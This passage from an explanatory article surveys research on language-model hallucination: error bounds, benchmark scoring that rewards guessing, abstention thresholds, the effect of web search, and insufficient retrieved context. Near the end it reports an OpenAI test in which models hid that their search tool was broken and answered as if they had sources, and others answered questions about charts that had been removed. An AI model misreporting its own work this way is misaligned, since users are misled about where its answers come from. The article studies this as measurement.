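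Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model gives each birthday it has learned a probability of 1 in 1,000, far above the cut-off of 1 in 364,000. It gives each statement about a missing person 1 in 365,000, just below the cut-off. The judge therefore rejects the true birthdays of the 200 missing people. These are 20% of the valid statements, but only 10% of the test, because the other half of the test consists of errors. The model and the text both give 80% of their probability to the 800 learned birthdays, so δ is 0, and the bound is:

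err ≥ 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%

The model makes a statement about a missing person 20% of the time and gets the date right in one out of 365 of those statements, so its actual error rate is 19.9%.

The general proof uses the same argument. Some true statements fall below the cut-off because the model hasn't learned them. A calibrated model must put as much total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does. False statements far outnumber true ones there, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

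Training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the cut-off, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number would make it better at predicting the text, and training is designed to find such improvements. This applies to any model that learns to match the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it produces one token at a time, and even if the training text contains no mistakes.

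### Birthdays that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training data, even though nobody can count them. The share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. In the birthday example, about 320 of the 1,600 training sentences, or 20%, concern a person who appears only once. This matches the share of people who are missing from the data, 200 out of 1,000.

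Kalai and colleagues call the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data the singleton rate. If that rate is 20% for birthdays, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rate indicates how many similar facts the model never saw. The model may have memorised the singletons themselves, so they aren't necessarily the facts it gets wrong.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

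err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday). With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the model must err at least 18% of the time. With only 1,600 examples, the third term is larger than 1, so the formula gives no information.

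Kalai and Vempala had proved a narrower version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first released in 2023. It covered facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, but not prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". The newer theory covers both, as well as errors with other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The question contained all the information needed, but the model reads tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning and counted correctly.

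The singleton rate helps explain why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. Legal and medical knowledge may include both facts that appear many times and facts that appear only once. For example, the main deadline in a state's tenancy law might appear in thousands of documents, and a local exception to it in only one.

However, the singleton rate gives only a minimum for the error rate. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' pages, CVs and other works' references, so they should have a low singleton rate. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

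### What post-training changes

A model can avoid errors by abstaining. If the birthday model said "I don't know" about all 200 missing people, it would make no errors. Its output would no longer match the training text, so δ would rise to 20% and the lower bound on its error rate would drop below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

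"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also concludes that a model that doesn't hallucinate must be poorly calibrated, but it uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense. Its measure, δ, compares how often the model makes certain statements with how often the training text does, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence in an answer with accuracy. A model that abstains on birthday questions has a large δ, but it could still be right as often as its stated confidence implies.

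Post-training can also harm calibration in the ordinary sense. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared training stages in four families of small open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The models were trained first on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In all four families, the second stage increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed.

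Most of this damage was reversible. When Moon adjusted each model's temperature, the calibration error after the second stage was within 0.015 of its earlier value. AUROC had hardly moved, so the training had made the probabilities more extreme without making them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Someone who has the token probabilities and a set of marked answers can correct for this, but the tenant can't because they see only a sentence.

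### Why right-or-wrong tests favour guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain much more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't because of how the field measures success. Most tests give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has to give someone's birthday without knowing the date. Picking any day, such as "September 10", earns a point about once in 365 tries, whereas abstaining never does. Over thousands of questions, such guesses make the model look better than a more careful one.

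Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

The results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, show how much accuracy scores can hide. OpenAI compared two of its models from 2025:

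| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison and added a version in which the question stated that errors carried no penalty. This change in the instructions cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63% to 2%. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 22%, slightly above o4-mini's 20%, but its errors rose from 21% to 77%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

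The same scoring also discourages developers from adopting techniques that reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple technique in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Search lets a model find more answers and so guess less often, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading holds for any model, with or without retrieval. Search also can't find some answers, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

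### A threshold that depends on the stakes

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and tell the model how large the penalty is. Any penalty implies a minimum confidence for answering, such as 90% for a penalty of nine points. These tests would state that threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention. If a model has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is:

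*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. The table shows what this means for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a 70% guess | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | Abstain |

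The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the right decision changes. A guess with a 70% chance of being right is fine in a pub quiz but a bad idea when the tenant could lose her whole claim. A model that answers both in the same way must either hold back too often in the quiz or guess too often in cases like the tenant's.

The penalty also changes which model scores higher. At a threshold of 0.5, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4, if their answers stayed the same. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more careful model, would have scored slightly higher by abstaining on every question.

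Most of the experiments in the *Nature* paper use an equivalent version that gives *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

### Whether models adjust when told the penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and wrote the scoring rule after each question. The models generally abstained more as the rule's threshold rose. At a threshold of 0.5, knowing the rule also improved their scores. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four still answered too often and scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

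Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely changed how often they answered when the penalty for errors changed. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of them were usually wrong. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

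The researchers also asked the models for their confidence and calculated how they would have scored if a simple program had applied the threshold to it. All ten would have scored better. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. However, all ten would still have scored below zero, the score a model gets by always abstaining. Even a perfect decision rule can't make up for badly inflated confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89% on these questions, with an ECE of 0.50.

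The studies used different questions, models and instructions, which may explain why one found some adjustment and the other almost none. Moon's experiments suggest the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. He gave small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) short factual questions with the scoring rule attached. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%.

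Despite this apparent caution, the models hardly responded to the stakes. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. On average, a model declined to answer 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which makes no sense if its confidence stayed the same.

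Moon then removed the need for the models to estimate their own confidence. He showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 0.8, for example, the model should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

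Confidence still plays some part in abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested for this link while controlling for question difficulty. According to Moon's summary, confidence predicted abstention, and in one model it helped to cause it. Large models also abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold, but they didn't follow the threshold closely. GPT-4o, for instance, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was more than 10% sure of.

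A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon took each model's probability that its own answer was true, corrected it using a set of marked answers, and let a program decide whether to show the answer. The program showed fewer answers when the stakes were higher, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, about people and things of varying fame, the results at 0.75 were worse than always abstaining. A hospital or law firm using this approach would therefore need marked answers to its own kinds of questions.

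### Training models to abstain

If stating the penalty isn't enough, developers can build it into training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Under these rewards, answering is better than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above 0.5, so the model learns one level of caution for every situation. Reinforced Hesitation (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty. RLCR trains the model to report its confidence accurately and leaves the decision to someone else.

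A single model that follows whatever threshold the user sets would be more useful. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, tried to train one by varying the threshold and stating it in the prompt, but the models' behavior didn't change with it. Its inventors blamed the difficulty of learning from so many thresholds at once, while the Reinforced Hesitation paper argued that one model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk.

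He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation in the training algorithm. It generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that six of eight attempts are wrong and two are abstentions:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
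| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards (abstention, error) | 0, −1 | 0, −9 |
| After subtracting the average | +0.75, −0.25 | +6.75, −2.25 |
| After also dividing by the standard deviation | +1.73, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58 |

The model learns from the last row, which is the same in both columns because the division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. This happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. If all the rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. Only groups that include correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and those were rare.

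He and colleagues removed the division. But the penalty then grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few high-threshold questions could dominate the training. They gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on. By the end, a correct answer scored 1 − *t* and an error scored −*t*. This scaling doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining, because it multiplies all the rewards for a given threshold by the same positive number.

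Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Earlier methods showed almost no change. This is good evidence that one model can learn to abstain more often when the prompt sets a higher threshold. But the model was still overconfident at the highest threshold, where a user asking for 90% accuracy would get about 81%.

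A model trained to be cautious can also lose that caution after a small change to the prompt. Moon used a different method to train a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but when he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%. A version trained on more thresholds followed them better, but it also lost its caution when he added the same sentence. The sentence has nothing to do with risk, and an ordinary user might well write something like it.

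### Objections to the theory

The mathematics is sound, but the claim that test scores keep models guessing is harder to establish. Training experiments such as He and colleagues' confirm that models abstain more when the reward favours it, but they don't prove that commercial models guess because of public benchmarks. Even OpenAI writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers also don't always choose the model that guesses more. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor. Some developers now publish other measures. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

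Ambiguity is a larger gap in the theory, which classifies every answer as valid or wrong from the question and answer alone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where the answer depends on something the user didn't say, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. A model could be perfectly calibrated about which answer is right for the typical person asking the tenant's question and still give her the wrong deadline. The scoring rule also doesn't account for the best response, which is to ask her where she lives, and ordinary grading would give that question no credit.

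The proposed remedy also assumes that someone sets the threshold, which users rarely do, as Kalai and colleagues note. The tenant won't add to her message that a wrong answer would hurt her nine times as much as a correct one would help. The model, or the company offering it, would have to infer the stakes from her question, and experiments with stated penalties don't test that ability.

### Where current models stand without retrieval

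Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, tests how much models know and whether they abstain when they don't. Its questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. It reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It ranges from −100 to 100, and always abstaining earns 0.
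- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. The hallucination rate divides those wrong answers by the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which gives about 57%. Leaving aside partial answers, about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong.

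Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates in the benchmark, at about 4%. When they don't give the right answer, they almost always abstain. They also answer fewer questions correctly than the top-scoring model. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2, so the two Gemini models score 64 at most. With a 4% hallucination rate, their accuracy can't be much above 65%.

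These results are a large improvement over November 2025, when the benchmark appeared and Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version of the benchmark is also harder, because the company removed questions that most models had learned to answer.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large or knowledgeable model. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. OpenAI makes the same point using Māori: a small model with no ability in the language can answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

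Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 comes first. At a threshold of 0.9, each wrong answer loses nine points. If Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers, it would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 per 100 questions, worse than abstaining every time. A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions and score about 46.

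## Answers with search switched on and off

The scores at the end of the previous section are for models working from memory, but ChatGPT can search the web by default. Web search is a form of RAG in which the model writes its own queries and reads the pages that come back. The most direct way to measure how much search helps is to give the same model the same questions with search on and off.

### Five models with and without browsing

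OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025, makes this comparison on three sets of questions. Two come from LongFact, which contains requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. The third, FActScore, contains requests for biographies of notable people. The table combines the report's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell gives the percentage of factual claims that were wrong, first without search and then with it.

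| Model | Broad concepts | Specific objects | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 (older) | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini (older) | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies. It made little difference for broad concepts, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it. This fits the singleton argument from the previous section. Details of someone's life are more likely than well-known concepts to be rare in the training data, and search lets a model look up details it never learned.

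A better model helped as well. On all three sets, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 made with it.

The grader was o3 itself. It listed every relevant factual claim in an answer, then took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. The model could therefore repeat a falsehood found on many websites, and the grader could mark it true. OpenAI used a similar grader on ChatGPT conversations, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 1 to 5%, so the differences between the cells are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

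Real conversations produced more errors than these test sets. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts typical of what people ask ChatGPT. With search on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, Samaa TV reported an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, falling to 5.8% with web access. AIGazine identifies the 5.8% as the share of responses with at least one major error, and puts the share of wrong claims at 0.8%. For gpt-5-thinking, it gives 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. One of these is lower than the matching figure from August and the other is higher, so the prompts, the grading or the model must have changed between the two reports, and figures from different reports therefore don't form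 a trend.

A response with several claims can be more likely to contain an error than any one of those claims. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts GPT-5.2's hallucination rate with browsing below 1% in five fields, including legal and regulatory questions. If the tenant gets an answer with eight claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. How much an error would harm her depends on whether it is in the deadline or in a side remark about deposits.

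### Real sources that don't support the claim

Researchers outside the AI companies have found much higher rates with a stricter test. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) told models to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model then looked up each source and, where necessary, read the full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support it, even if the claim was true. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so for those the researchers counted responses that used software packages or functions that don't exist.

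They ran two of the models both ways. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, without and then with web search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Coding | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

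Search reduced wrong references much more than it reduced unsupported claims about the sources. On the research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A model can confirm from a search result that a paper exists, but it has to open the paper to find out what it says, and many papers are PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%, possibly because it cited encyclopedias more often.

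One of the misgrounded claims was about SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the previous section. The model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper correctly, but the paper says the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

Search didn't help GPT-5.2 with law at all. One reason may be that many of the questions are bar exam problems. In one, a man is accused of assault, and the question is whether a witness can testify that the man said, the night before, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A web page can state the hearsay rule and list its exceptions, but the model still has to decide whether an exception covers the man's statement.

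The exact rates are again uncertain. On about 120 claims from the research questions, the automatic judge agreed with people 97% of the time about references and 88% of the time about content.

Comparable figures from other developers are harder to find. Google's FACTS benchmark scores models both from memory and with search, but on different questions, so the comparison is only rough. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, GPT-5 got 55.8% and 77.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% and 73.2%. The gap between the best and worst of these models was 46 percentage points from memory and only 11 with search. These scores don't show how often Claude abstained instead of giving a wrong answer. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview tested factual accuracy only without web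 search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to that report.

### Searching compared with thinking longer

Search also produced a large gain in an experiment on climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, ends many statements in its reports with a label such as "(high confidence)", based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose the original label for each from "low", "medium", "high" and "very high".

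Random guessing would get 25%, and three college-educated people without climate expertise got 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, got 48.7% without search and 89.3% with it. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that limited access to evidence holds models back more than limited reasoning ability does.

A simpler explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that a search for a test statement can return the answer, because the IPCC's reports are public and print each statement with its label at the end. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Gemini could find a published label, but weak evidence that it could judge the strength of climate research from the studies themselves.

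Longer reasoning didn't produce a similar gain. The researchers varied how many tokens of reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash could write before answering:

| Reasoning limit (tokens) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 41.7% |
| 64–192 | up to 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

With 300 statements, each of these figures has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the small early gain may be chance. The effect on the labels was larger. When the researchers converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3, Flash's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a limit of 384 tokens. On a second set of questions, about how strongly the evidence links substances and exposures to cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%. Lacombe and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a model can overrate the strength of scientific evidence while being properly unsure of its own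 answer.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored, but it can't supply a label the model never learned, so it makes sense that reasoning did so little here. Longer reasoning isn't always harmful, either. On HalluHard's legal questions, without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% with a medium amount, and fell to 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting.

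### Flagged errors and a broken search tool

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two newer tests. The first reuses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI gives each conversation to a new model and checks whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged one. The improvement was greatest at settings that allow very little reasoning. OpenAI had found Sol only slightly less error-prone than GPT-5.5 on this kind of test, so Astra's improvement was also larger than Sol's.

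These results don't give an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the rates should be much higher than in normal conversations, because an earlier model had already made a mistake in every conversation in the test. The test also misses errors that users don't notice, because it includes only conversations they flagged. If the tenant believed a wrong deadline, her conversation would never enter the test. The comparison may also favour Astra somewhat if Sol made some of the flagged mistakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% with Sol to 4.2% with Astra, but it doesn't name the test, so those figures can't supply an error rate for ordinary use either.

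The second test gives a model a task that would normally need a search, but without access to the search tool. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that search was unavailable. Such a failure is particularly misleading because someone using a chatbot with search will assume the answer comes from sources. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

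This also differs from an ordinary error rate. The tool is broken in every test case, which is presumably rare in practice, and OpenAI left out the standing instructions that discourage this behaviour in its own products. The test also checks whether the model admits the problem, and an answer that hides it could still be correct.

Models had already improved a lot on an earlier version of this test. In August 2025, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with disabled or faulty tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them. That December, the rate for GPT-5.2 was 9.1%.

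But a model that abstains when one kind of information is missing may still answer when another kind is. OpenAI also asked questions about scientific charts after removing the charts. GPT-5.1 answered anyway in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 54%. When the prompt required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2's rate rose to 88.8%. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over abstaining. A tenant who writes "just give me the number of years" is also asking for a strict format.

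### Facts that a page states outright

The biggest gains in these experiments came when the model lacked a fact that some page states outright, such as a birth year in a biography or the confidence label the IPCC prints after a sentence. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions about such facts, and gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly without the web. Fan and colleagues report a score of 95.1% with web access and consider the benchmark nearly saturated, since about 3% of its reference answers are probably wrong.

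For questions like these, the system mainly has to find the right page and copy from it correctly. There may be no such page for the tenant's question. The best page a search can find might give the limit for written leases but not oral ones, or state only that time limits for housing claims vary with the type of agreement. Or one page might give a limit of six years and another four, with nothing to show which is out of date. The comparisons in this section don't separate out such cases, so the average error rate with search on could be low even if the rate is high where the pages are incomplete, too general or contradictory.

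## Retrieved text that does not contain the answer

A passage can be about the right subject and still lack the fact a user needs. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a trivia question about the "Page Not Found" error, code 404. According to the question, the code is named after room 404 in a famous laboratory, and the user wants to know which one. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is highly relevant, but it doesn't mention the laboratory (CERN). A model that has only this passage must answer from memory, guess or abstain.

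"Sufficient Context", a study by Google researchers including Rashtchian and Juan, measured how often retrieved text lacks the answer and what the model does in those cases. The examples of Mia's sport and Ali's country come from this study.

### What counts as sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a context *C* sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. The model may combine facts from several passages, but it may not add a connecting fact that they leave out. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to determine where Bob was born. It becomes enough if the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

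The definition doesn't mention the true answer, so a program can apply it while a user waits, before anyone has checked the answer. But a passage with a wrong answer also counts as sufficient. For example, an outdated statute that gives the tenant two years is sufficient context for telling her she has two years. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) created passages like this by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, then tested small models with prompts that allowed them to abstain. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

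If the retrieved passages support several answers, they are sufficient only if they also contain enough information to choose between them, such as the sentence about Ali's train to Marseille. If the question itself is ambiguous, the passages must contain an answer for each thing the user might mean, as they do for the two Mias. But a model with sufficient context can still pick the wrong Mia. Similarly, a page listing the deadline in every state would be sufficient for the tenant's question, but she would get a wrong answer if the model assumed the wrong state.

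*When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that the label is also all or nothing. If the tenant asks how long she has and which court to use, and the passages cover only the court, the model should tell her which court to use and abstain on how long she has.

### How often the context falls short

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, label more than a thousand questions. They gave it one worked example and told it to break each question into steps, check whether the passages covered each step, and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, the model agreed with them 93% of the time, or 87% without the worked example. Searching the passages for the correct answer matched the human labels in 81% of cases, but that method only works when the answer is already known.

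The researchers then labelled questions from three standard datasets.

| Dataset | Type of question | Source of the passages | Insufficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FreshQA | Facts that can change over time | Web pages that people chose to support the answer | 23% |
| Musique | Two to four linked facts | Twenty passages supplied with each question | 55% |
| HotPotQA | One fact or several linked facts | Five passages found by a search program | 56% |

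The FreshQA figure is the most surprising, because people had picked those pages by hand. Raising the limit on retrieved text from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made practically no difference. But the researchers weren't trying to build the best possible search, so a well-run commercial system might do better than these percentages.

### What models did with it

The clearest results come from the 115 cases with human labels, because they don't depend on the automatic labeller. The table gives the percentage of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers for each of the five models, all from 2024.

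| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

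Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the problem most clearly. It was almost never wrong when the context was sufficient, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when the context was insufficient. A user who had learned to trust its answers in the first condition would have had no warning about the second. GPT-4o was wrong about equally often in both. Only 52 cases had insufficient context, so each one changes the error rates for that condition by about two percentage points.

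Models also abstained less when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. Retrieval is meant to replace abstentions with correct answers, so the drop is a problem only to the extent that wrong answers replace them instead.

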